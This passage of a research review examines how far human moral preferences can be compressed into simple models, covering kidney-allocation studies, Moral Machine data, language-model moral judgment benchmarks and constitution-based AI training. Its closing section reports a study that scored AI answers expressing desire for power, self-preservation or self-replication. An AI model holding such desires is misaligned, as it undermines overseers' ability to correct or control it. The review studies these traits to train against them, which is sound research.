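With more repetitions, researchers can measure each person's usual answer directly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people, who made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how much they could work after the transplant and how obese they were. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order.

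Almost everyone agreed on three of these pairs, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they gave their usual answer 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time. The spread between participants implies a margin of error of about four points either way.

These figures are accuracy ceilings, so they can't be compared directly with the reversal rates in the trolley study. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The ceilings are also slightly too high, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same answers they were scoring. Someone who chose each of twenty answers by tossing a coin would appear 59% consistent on average, rather than 50%.

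Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On one contested pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They were least consistent when a weighted sum fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between consistency and the difference in scores). The softmax rule predicts this pattern, so a model can predict how often someone's answers will vary even when it can't predict their answer on a particular occasion.

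Some of the inconsistency may be real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. For the 153 least consistent people, models fitted to one session made more errors as more questions passed since that session, in three of four tests. Noise alone should not produce this pattern, because a model would then predict the next week's answers as well as the next day's.

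More consistent participants tended to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired or have worked out what they thought. The researchers point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, although the answer matters when deciding whether a model should copy the earlier or later answers.

### Do noisy answers hide a consistent ranking?

A model that gives every option a value assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If people's moral preferences were circular, no such model could fit them, however much data it was trained on.

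*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested 28 people individually and found that each person's choices were consistent with a single transitive ranking plus noise. This is a lenient standard, because a person only has to choose the higher-ranked option in each pair more often than not. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of majority choices are transitive, so someone with no ranking would often pass. The test becomes much harder with more options, and with five, only 120 of 1,024 patterns pass.

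The single-ranking model performed poorly when limited to low error rates. In the best-fitting account, each person is uncertain about the ranking and answers from different rankings at different times, each of them transitive. This is encouraging for compact models because it suggests that the noise doesn't come from a kind of preference they can't represent.

Even a consistent ranking may depend on how researchers ask for it. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals*, across six studies with 719 participants, that people's moral ranking of two actions can flip when the method of asking changes. A model fitted to one kind of question may therefore rank actions wrongly for another.

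### Separate weights for each person

The Moral Machine models described earlier use the same weights for every visitor. Kim and colleagues let the weights vary from person to person. The difficulty is that a session has only thirteen dilemmas, too few to estimate a separate weight for each of the model's abstract features, such as "young" or "doctor". They therefore assume that each person's weights are drawn from a bell curve around the average of a group, such as a country:

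$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of person $i$'s weights, $w^g$ is the group's average and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ and which weights go together. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. With few answers from a person, the estimate of $w_i$ stays close to the group's average, and it moves away as evidence accumulates. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, one answer about an infant informs the estimates of both weights.

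Kim and colleagues fitted the model to the first eight answers from each of 4 to 128 visitors and predicted the other five. They report gains over a model with one set of weights for everybody and over a model fitted to each visitor separately. The separately fitted model did not improve as the sample grew, because it learned nothing about one visitor from the others. The paper shows the gains only on a graph, without giving numbers. They probably understate what individual weights could add, because the model had only eight answers per person to learn from.

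The kidney data suggest the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that neural networks fitted separately to each participant made fewer errors than a language model trained on all participants' answers. The two kinds of model also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due only to pooling.

### What countries share

Researchers could also try to predict disagreement from where people live. The original Moral Machine study sorted 130 countries into three clusters, labeled Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

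*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used the same website to collect 70,000 people's answers to three classic trolley dilemmas. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice one person to save five in the switch version, 72% in the loop version and 51% in the footbridge version. The order was the same in all 42 countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* mentions a 45-country study with broadly similar results.

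The sizes of the effects were less uniform. Among countries with large samples, the gap between the switch and the loop was about the same, but the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied considerably. Overall willingness to sacrifice also varied, and was lower in China and Japan than in the United States. One formula could therefore give the right order for every country, but only with a different bias for each country and a different weight on whatever makes the footbridge worse.

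Across 23 countries, people were more willing to sacrifice where new relationships are easier to form (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67). Asian countries accounted for most of this pattern. Awad and colleagues suggest that people avoid unpopular opinions where friends are hard to replace. They also conclude that the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* says they offer no evidence for this. The participants were self-selected website visitors, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the countries' populations may differ from one another more than these samples do.

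Nationality is a weak predictor of an individual's answer, even when countries differ widely. Suppose 60% of people in one country would push the man and 40% in another. Knowing someone's country raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but explains only 4% of the variance in single answers, with the other 96% lying within countries.

### Thresholds people describe and models barely need

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, and many described reasoning that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. Some cared only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

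The weights also changed with the context. One interviewee gave waiting time more weight in a pair where the patients were closer on everything else. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, including one who had dismissed patients' future working hours as irrelevant and then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments. Many said that assigning weights to features was the strategy closest to their own, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

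In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies and warned that standard choice models are likely to give wrong results about moral decisions, partly because people rely on rules of thumb. If so, a model that includes such rules should predict better.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built such a model. It first transforms each feature, for example by ignoring differences above a threshold, and can let one feature change how the others count. It then adds up the results. They fitted it separately to each of 55 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, and to five simulated people programmed to use rules like those from the interviews. The table shows accuracy on held-out choices.

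| Model | Smaller kidney study | Larger kidney study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Thresholds and interactions | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The four-point gain on the simulated people shows that the method can find thresholds when they exist. With real people the gain was at most one point, much like the gain from interactions in the Moral Machine data. Perhaps people apply their rules less strictly than they say, or describe rules they made up afterwards to justify a choice. The features also took few values, and when a patient can have only zero, one or two dependents, a straight line approximates a threshold well.

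The extra detail may still be useful for understanding how people decide, even when it barely improves prediction. In the richer model of one participant's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and life expectancy counted only for patients with no dependents. The richer model was 78% accurate for this person and the weighted sum was 76% accurate, but the weighted sum gives a misleading account of how the person chose.

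### Dividing up the errors

The contested kidney pairs allow a direct estimate of how much error comes from disagreement and how much from noise. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can do no better than predict the more popular choice, but one that has enough data on each person can predict that person's usual choice.

| Contested pair | Predicting the popular choice | Predicting each person's usual choice |
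|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 86% |
| B | 53% | 86% |
| C | 72% | 88% |

On average, accuracy rises from the one-size-fits-all model's 63% to 87%. About two thirds of that model's errors therefore come from disagreement between people, and more data about each person could remove them. The remaining third, about 13 errors in every 100 answers, come from noise, and no model could remove them using only the person's identity and the patients' features. On the uncontested pairs, both methods are right about 99% of the time.

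An ordinary weighted sum can come close to this limit with enough data. In the larger kidney study, with several hundred answers from each person, it was 89% accurate. Across all six repeated pairs, contested and uncontested, people matched their own usual answers 93% of the time. If those pairs are typical, thresholds, interactions and imprecise weights can together account for only about four percentage points of error.

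Nobody can divide the prediction errors on the Moral Machine data into noise and disagreement, because hardly any visitor saw the same dilemma twice. Kim and colleagues' results imply that some of the errors come from disagreement between people. In the controlled experiments, researchers mostly predicted averages over many people, which hide both noise and disagreement.

If tiredness or mood changes people's answers, a model that included measures of either could predict some of the variation now treated as noise. Collecting more answers from each person would improve predictions less for people whose priorities are shifting, because their older answers go out of date.

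## Everyday situations in plain language

The kidney studies described each patient with a list of five facts. Someone who hears a friend talk about a quarrel at work has to work out from the story who did what, who suffered, what each person intended and which rules applied. People do this almost without noticing, but a formula can't do it, so a model of everyday moral judgment has to extract these features from the story before it can combine them.

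Judging everyday situations takes background knowledge, because a small change in wording can change how ethical an act seems. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), people rated acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave an average rating of −2.5 to taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win, and 1.2 to running on the course in order to win. The two descriptions share nearly all their words, and a reader has to know how a race works to see why the first is worse.

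Most attempts to supply this knowledge use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

### Collections of everyday judgments

The Commonsense Norm Bank pairs short descriptions of everyday acts with moral verdicts. Its creators report that it contains 1.7 million judgments, and they used it to train Delphi, a language model that returns a verdict on any act a user describes. According to Schröder and colleagues, Delphi picked up biases and cultural limitations from its training data.

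To build the ETHICS benchmark, a standard test for language models, one group of people wrote short cases and another group labelled them. Nie, Zhang and colleagues point out in *MoCa* that this method produces many examples quickly, but that the cases are often carelessly written and people mostly agree about them. A model's high score on such cases therefore reveals little about how it would judge dilemmas.

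Scruples instead uses real disputes from the discussion site Reddit, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and pairs each account with other users' verdicts. These stories are closer to ordinary life than trolley problems, but the writer has a stake in the verdict and decides which facts to mention. The posts also differ from one another in dozens of ways at once. If readers side with a woman who skipped her sister's wedding, the reason could be the sister's earlier insults, the cost of the flight or the way she tells the story. Nie and colleagues observe that such material lacks the experimental control of psychologists' vignettes.

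### From Delphi to current models

Delphi's early scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they depended heavily on the test. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Delphi substantially outperformed GPT-4. But Nie and colleagues found that Delphi matched people's verdicts on moral dilemmas from psychology papers 23% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports more recent results on cases about commonsense morality, justice, virtue and utilitarianism, four of the categories in ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all of which now have successors, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of cases. Several models exceeded 90% on commonsense morality, but justice was harder.

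Agreement among the annotators was also 88%, but this appears to be agreement between pairs, which is a lower standard than the noise ceiling. With three annotators, for example, 88% agreement between pairs would mean that each matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

Larger models also tend to match human preferences more closely. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences in the self-driving car dilemmas. On average, a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people's preferences. But size explained only half the variation between models, so training must matter too.

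### Predicting the average rating

The best-known result uses a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 sixteen rated examples and then had it rate 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, so they explained about 90% of the variance between scenarios. The correlation was still above 0.93 for separate gender and age groups.

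A correlation this high can come from easy cases. Schröder and colleagues collected new ratings for lightly edited versions of thirty of the scenarios. People's average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 3.4 for the sixteen good acts and from −3.5 to −2.0 for the fourteen bad acts. A predictor that only sorted the acts into good and bad would have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. GPT-4o-mini, a later and smaller relative of GPT-4, also scored 0.99. But its correlation, calculated from the published ratings, was only about 0.56 within the bad acts and about −0.1 within the good acts. Its ratings separated good acts from bad but did not show which good acts people admired most. The full set of 464 scenarios may contain more middling cases, so the 0.95 could reflect finer distinctions than these thirty allow.

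Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario so that its meaning changed, as in the marathon example. People's average ratings moved by 2.2 points, but GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.4. It rated running on the marathon course at −3.9, about the same as taking the shortcut. It rated a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners at 3.8, while people rated it at −1.4. Across four models, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.46–0.64. About 190 people rated each version, so noise in the human averages is far too small to explain the drop.

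Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. Their evidence is weaker for current models. All four models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they acknowledge that larger models have become better at negations and opposites, a classic source of such errors. Some of the new sentences were also bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". But the experiment shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 on familiar cases and still seriously misread unfamiliar ones.

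Other features of a question can distort the results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Researchers also have not agreed on what would show that simulated participants are a valid way to study people, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026).

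Dillion and colleagues cautioned that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on features that are obvious in a text, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. They also noted that a language model behaves like a single participant, so it approximates the average judgment better than the variation among people. A model that predicts the average well would still not account for the disagreement between people, which caused most of the errors on the contested kidney choices.

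### The same verdicts with different weights

Two judges can agree on most cases for different reasons. Suppose one condemns any harm done by physical force, and the other condemns any harm used as a means to an end. If eight of ten stories have either both features or neither, the judges will agree on those eight, and only the other two can show that they follow different principles.

Nie and colleagues built MoCa to look for such differences. They transcribed 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, had experts mark which factors each story contained, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers per story. Most of the stories ask what caused an event. The 62 moral ones come from four papers and vary five factors:

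- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether it requires personal force
- whether it would have happened anyway
- whether the agent also benefits
- whether the agent intervenes on the source of the danger or on a potential victim

The researchers sorted the stories into those most people accepted, those most people rejected, and "ambiguous" ones, where between 40% and 60% accepted the act. GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested, choosing the right category for 42% of the moral stories. This is a poor result, because 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, and a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. However, the categories are noisy because each story had only 25 answers. A dilemma that divides the public evenly would fall outside the ambiguous range nearly a quarter of the time.

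To estimate the weight of each factor, Nie and colleagues compared the average answer to stories that had it with the average answer to stories that didn't. People were less willing to permit harm that required personal force, and of the models, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency. People were also more lenient when the harm was a side effect, but no model clearly was. These weights are rough because, with so few stories, some factors may tend to occur together, and comparing averages can then credit one factor with another's effect.

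These models are now obsolete, but two studies from 2026 found similar differences in newer ones. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared the reasons people and models gave for their verdicts, and the reasons differed much more than the verdicts did. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) examined judgments of people who either disclosed something or kept silent. When people and models had the same first-hand scenario, their average ratings of the person's moral character correlated at 0.90 to 0.95, though with only four conditions, correlations this high could easily occur by chance. Disclosure sharply raised every model's rating of how altruistic the person's motives were, but it hardly changed the human ratings.

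*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* calls "interpreting alignment as explanation" a fallacy. When a language model predicts people's verdicts, we learn that the text contains enough information to predict them, but not which features people used or how they combined them.

### Letting a language model find the features

In a hybrid system, a language model answers questions about a story, and a formula turns the answers into a judgment. Researchers can inspect the formula's weights, which is hard to do with a language model's weights.

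Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, tested three versions of a model on 148 short stories about breaking rules. The stories were about Hank and his neighbour's property, cutting in line, or jumping into a pool at a summer camp that had banned "cannonballs" because the splashes would ruin children's art. In the first version, GPT-4 chose and rated the features, and a linear regression combined the ratings. In the second, the researchers took the features from earlier psychology studies. The third did the same, but also replaced the regression with a formula from those studies where one existed. For the Hank stories, it used the two-parameter bargaining formula, which compares the stranger's offer with the cost of the damage.

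| Who picks the features | Who rates them | What combines them | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | GPT-4 answers directly | 84% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83% | 10 points |
| Researchers | GPT-4 | Regression | 84% | 10 points |
| Researchers | GPT-4 | Published formulas | 84% | 11 points |
| Researchers | People | Published formulas | 88% | 8 points |

The average error is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentage of people who accept the act. The hybrids were no better than GPT-4 at predicting what the majority would say, but they were much better at predicting its size. GPT-4's direct answers seem to have been close to all-or-nothing, which does not lower accuracy.

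Part of this advantage comes from fitting the regressions to people's percentages, while GPT-4 was given only the story. A fairer comparison would also have adjusted GPT-4's answers to the human data, for example by replacing every "acceptable" with the average percentage for the cases it called acceptable. The paper doesn't mention testing on held-out stories, so the hybrids' errors may be larger on new ones.

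A second experiment used the fishing hook scenario again. When asked directly, GPT-4 predicted the majority judgment correctly only half the time, and its predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.66. When GPT-4 instead estimated how well things would go if everyone interested used the hook, and the universalization formula turned those estimates into predictions, the predictions matched the majority every time and the correlation rose to 0.92. The correlation was 0.96 when the formula used people's own estimates.

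GPT-4's estimates were less useful than people's for predicting human judgments because they were too accurate. In the story, the fish are safe until a certain number of people use the hook, and GPT-4's estimates matched this. People expected things to get worse as the number approached that limit. They also tended to overestimate the cost of repairing the damage to Hank's neighbour's property. To predict human judgments, a system has to estimate the features as people perceive them, including their mistakes.

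The researchers themselves still decided which formula applied to each group of stories, and Kwon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to automate this choice. Most kinds of moral case have no published formula.

### COMETH: learning the contexts as well

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to automate more of the process in *Morality is Contextual*. Their system, COMETH, learns from 300 one-sentence scenarios, fifty for each of six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. Each of 101 participants rated fifty scenarios as "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about seventeen judgments.

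In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Three people blamed the farmer, four were neutral and ten supported him. COMETH first uses a language model to identify the act, here shooting someone. It then groups scenarios about the same kind of act if people's answers to them were similar. Next, the language model lists five features that scenarios in each group tend to share, such as "late at night", and marks which scenarios have them. The features must be descriptive, so the model can't use words such as "justified". Finally, a softmax formula weights the features to predict which group a new scenario belongs to, and COMETH uses that group's most common answer as its prediction.

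In tests on held-out scenarios, COMETH predicted the most popular human answer 55% to 63% of the time, depending on the language model and the instructions. The paper's summary describes this as roughly double the 30% that the same models achieve when asked directly, but its detailed results give averages of 31% to 64% for direct questions. Some of these are unreliable. With one set of instructions, the model Llama gave no usable answer to any euthanasia scenario and still received a score of 100% on them. The largest model, Qwen, always gave a usable answer, so its score of 44% to 46% is the best baseline. COMETH raised it to between 57% and 63%, but only by doing much better on some acts and worse on others:

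| Act | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so Qwen's 15% on euthanasia suggests that its verdicts systematically differed from these participants' verdicts. COMETH could correct for this because it had learned from their answers. It would also be useful to test a rule that always gives the most popular verdict for each kind of act, since that rule would draw on the survey without using any features.

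Most of COMETH's errors arise when it has to recognise the context. If it already knows which group a scenario belongs to, the group's most common answer is right about 90% of the time. This figure is inflated because the groups come from the answers themselves. Accuracy drops to about 60% when COMETH has to infer the group from the text. The published examples show why, as COMETH marks features that the scenarios don't contain. For a father who steals food to feed his starving children, it marks "snacks from cafeteria", "winter essentials" and "from warehouses" as present. For the farmer scenario, it marks "armed attacker", although the sentence doesn't mention a weapon.

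The formula also works poorly without learned weights. Without the step that learns how much each feature matters, average scores fell to between 17% and 40%. Which features work best depends on the act. Features the researchers wrote themselves scored 90% on euthanasia but 44% on killing to protect, where the language models' features scored 82% to 94%.

### A short rule on top of a very large model

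The hybrids suggest that a short combination rule may be enough once something else has done the recognising. In Hank's case, a rule with two adjustable numbers turned GPT-4's estimates into fairly good predictions of how many people would approve. But measured by description length, the whole system is far from compact, because it includes GPT-4. Even GPT-3.5, its predecessor, has more than 175 billion parameters, according to Dillion and colleagues.

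How much of the system's size counts as part of moral judgment depends on the features it estimates. Estimating the cost of repairing a neighbour's windows takes knowledge of glass and wages, which a system needs for many other purposes. If all moral features were like this, the specifically moral part of the system could be small, however large the rest was. But one of the pool questions in Kwon and colleagues' study is how much the child *needed* to jump in. Answering it requires a judgment about which needs matter, so the language model does some of the moral weighing before the formula is applied. Arguments about the complexity of human values depend partly on how many features require this kind of judgment.

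COMETH is the stricter test because it bans evaluative words. Its scores were lower, but it also used much smaller language models and learned from only fifty scenarios per act, so the scores don't show that descriptive features are insufficient. There is some evidence that language models acquire moral distinctions without special training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their internal representations separate different kinds of moral concern after general training on text.

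### Context moves people and models differently

A language model that supplies the features must detect the same changes in a situation that people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, such as smuggling an illegal medicine for a sick person. They gave each dilemma up to three variations. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victim's suffering vividly, and the third turned a stranger into a relative or friend.

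Almost all of the 22 models shifted toward breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits shifted the models most on average. In a survey of 132 people on twenty of the dilemmas, the relationship had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by suffering at 11 and benefits at 8.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether variations in the dilemmas would affect its judgments in the same way as theirs. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and a much weaker model, OpenHermes, agreed on 35%. But when Sauter and Schirmer compared which dilemmas each variation affected most, OpenHermes resembled people more closely for benefits (a correlation of 0.52 versus 0.40) and for suffering (0.61 versus 0.50).

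The human data in this comparison are imprecise. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. The shift between two such groups has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift, so even a perfect model of the public would have correlated only modestly with these data. Averaging over twenty dilemmas reduces this error, but the difference between 12 points for relationships and 8 for benefits could still be chance. The survey shows that context affects people, but it is too small to establish which kind of context affects them most.

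A model can recognize that relationships affect what people do and still give them little weight when judging what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put 1,296 questions to six models about witnessing a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Asked whether reporting the crime is right, the models typically said yes in more than 90% of cases, and closeness made little difference. Asked whether people *do* report it, they predicted far less reporting of friends and family. In a case about a burglary by someone's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting it is right but that people would not do it, and mentioned loyalty only when predicting what people would do.

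The models therefore detected the relationship and its importance to people, but it had little effect on their judgments of what is right. A hybrid system could correct this kind of error, because a formula fitted to human judgments could give the relationship more weight. Sauter and Schirmer also made a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity as it answered. Neither method guarantees that one weight will work in every situation. For example, being someone's mother may excuse smuggling medicine for them but make it worse to give them a job, so a formula with a single weight for closeness would get one of these cases wrong.

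## Evidence from AI training: how few principles can carry human preferences

Developers can give an AI system human preferences as a large collection of examples or as a short text. Several research groups have directly tested how far preferences can be compressed by trying to turn the examples into a short text and measuring how much was lost. However, most of their data are choices between chatbot answers, which people make partly based on tone and layout.

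In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers use these choices to train a separate language model, called a preference model or reward model, to score the chatbot's answers. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. The reward model relates scores to choices through the softmax rule, under which an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen. The Moral Machine models use the same formula, but a reward model computes the values with billions of adjustable numbers instead of twenty-two.

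Training on written principles uses a language model instead of people to compare answers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model reads a question, two answers and one principle picked at random from a list, the constitution. The probability it gives to each answer being better replaces a human choice, and the rest of the training is the same. The constitution may be only a few sentences long, but a large language model has to interpret it for tens of thousands of pairs.

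### Recovering principles from comparisons

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with comparisons people have already made and searches for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. A language model first proposes reasons for the choice in each pair, such as a preference for the more polite answer. The method then merges near-duplicates and tests how often each remaining principle leads to the answer people chose. It drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs and keeps those that best match people's choices.

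A language model asked only to pick the best answer already agrees with people most of the time, because it has learned from similar preferences. This makes it hard to test how much a recovered constitution adds. On a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people, adding one made almost no difference. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the "correct" answer was the one most people had rejected, and recovered a constitution from 65 of the reversed comparisons. On 65 new ones, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with the constitution and 27% without it. When they used 324 comparisons to recover the constitution and another 324 to test it, the figures were 61% and 34%.

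The right ceiling for these scores is well below 100%. If GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time, it agreed with the original ones 73% of the time, so the single instruction "choose the answer you think is worse" should score about 73% on the reversed labels. That would be 23 percentage points above guessing, and the constitution achieved 16 of those points, or about 70%. The share was almost the same in the larger run (11 of 16 points). A short list of principles conveyed most, but not all, of the preference that GPT-4o could already express.

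The result also depends on which model applies the constitution. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the reversed labels when it used constitutions written by GPT-4o. On the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often with a constitution than without one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o focused on the listed principles and lost some of its finer distinctions.

Single principles do much worse. In one large data set, the principle of choosing the overly long answer applied to 97% of pairs but matched people's choices in only 57% of those. In the set of 648 comparisons, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list matched people's choices in 73% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to only 12% of pairs. Someone who followed it and guessed on the rest would match people's choices about 53% of the time.

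Few people would endorse "choose the overly long answer" as a principle. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several lists might fit the data equally well. A recovered constitution is a compact description of the choices, but the people who made those choices may have had other reasons.

### Predicting choices from thirty-two features

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predict people's preferences from numerical features instead of written principles. They use an existing AI model to convert each of two answers into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder redescribes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples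 ("uses emojis", for instance), and a logistic regression weights the features to predict which answer people chose.

Across seven data sets, the features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. They achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full lists of numbers. Together, these figures imply that the full lists achieve about 80% of the reward model's improvement, so more of the loss comes from how the method represents the text as numbers than from reducing those numbers to 32 features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which presents a very similar method, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable signal in six data sets.

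The hybrid model of the Moral Machine data did better on the same measure, with 94% of its neural network's improvement in AUC. But that model started with the website designers' list of characters, while Movva and colleagues had to find their features in free text. Their ceiling is also less certain than a noise ceiling, because they did not measure how consistently people choose. Larger reward models did about equally well, which suggests that size was not limiting performance, but some of the reward model's errors may still be predictable.

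One list of features may work for all these data sets, but the weights differ between them. On LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request, often a harmful one, lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In a data set that developers use to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Jokes and informality helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in some of the other data sets.

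A weight can also misrepresent what people value. In one data set, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the judges were politically left or center. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the judges seem to have disliked answers that strayed from the point. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

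### Describing a person in a short text

A single set of weights also ignores differences between people, and those differences caused about two thirds of its errors on the contested kidney choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a short text can capture such differences. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a "value profile", with entries such as "High tolerance for offensive language". Another language model then uses the profile to predict that person's other ratings.

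The researchers divide the improvement in prediction from the profile by the improvement from the original ratings, which gives a share much like completeness. The profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in all four large data sets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments.

The 70% figure measures how well the profile summarizes what the model could learn about someone from their past ratings, not how much of their ratings it explains. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with their past ratings and 0.93 with the profile. The profile keeps 70% of the usable information but lowers the error by only 7%. Most of the model's accuracy may still come from understanding the question and knowing how people in general would answer it.

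The result for moral judgments needs a further caution, because the "raters" in that data set are about 4,500 values, rights and duties, each of which Sorensen and colleagues treated as if it were a person with opinions. In one example, the second model gave a 92% chance that refusing a vaccine is moral when the profile stressed individual liberty, and a 94% chance that it is immoral when the profile stressed the collective good. The data therefore show that a short text can convey how a value bears on many cases, but they show little about how many values it takes to describe a person.

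A few types can sometimes account for much of what real people prefer, as in the Swiss experiments on dividing money. Sorting everyone into two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about ratings of toxic language and 51% for political opinions. Eight profiles did about as well as a separate one for each person. Grouping was much less effective for hate speech. Demographic facts such as age and country helped little, except that party politics predicted political opinions.

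### One general principle or many specific ones

The studies above compress choices that people have already made. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead asked how short a constitution could be and still produce good behavior. They first wrote four specific principles against each of five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. They then replaced these principles with general ones that amount to "do what's best for humanity".

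The cleanest comparison used two preference models, one trained with general principles and the other with specific ones, on the same questions and pairs of answers. Both models then scored pairs of harmless and risky answers concerning nine related traits. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on several traits. The general principles did worst on identity, where their model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. This may be because an AI system's claim to an identity has no obvious connection with what is good for humanity.

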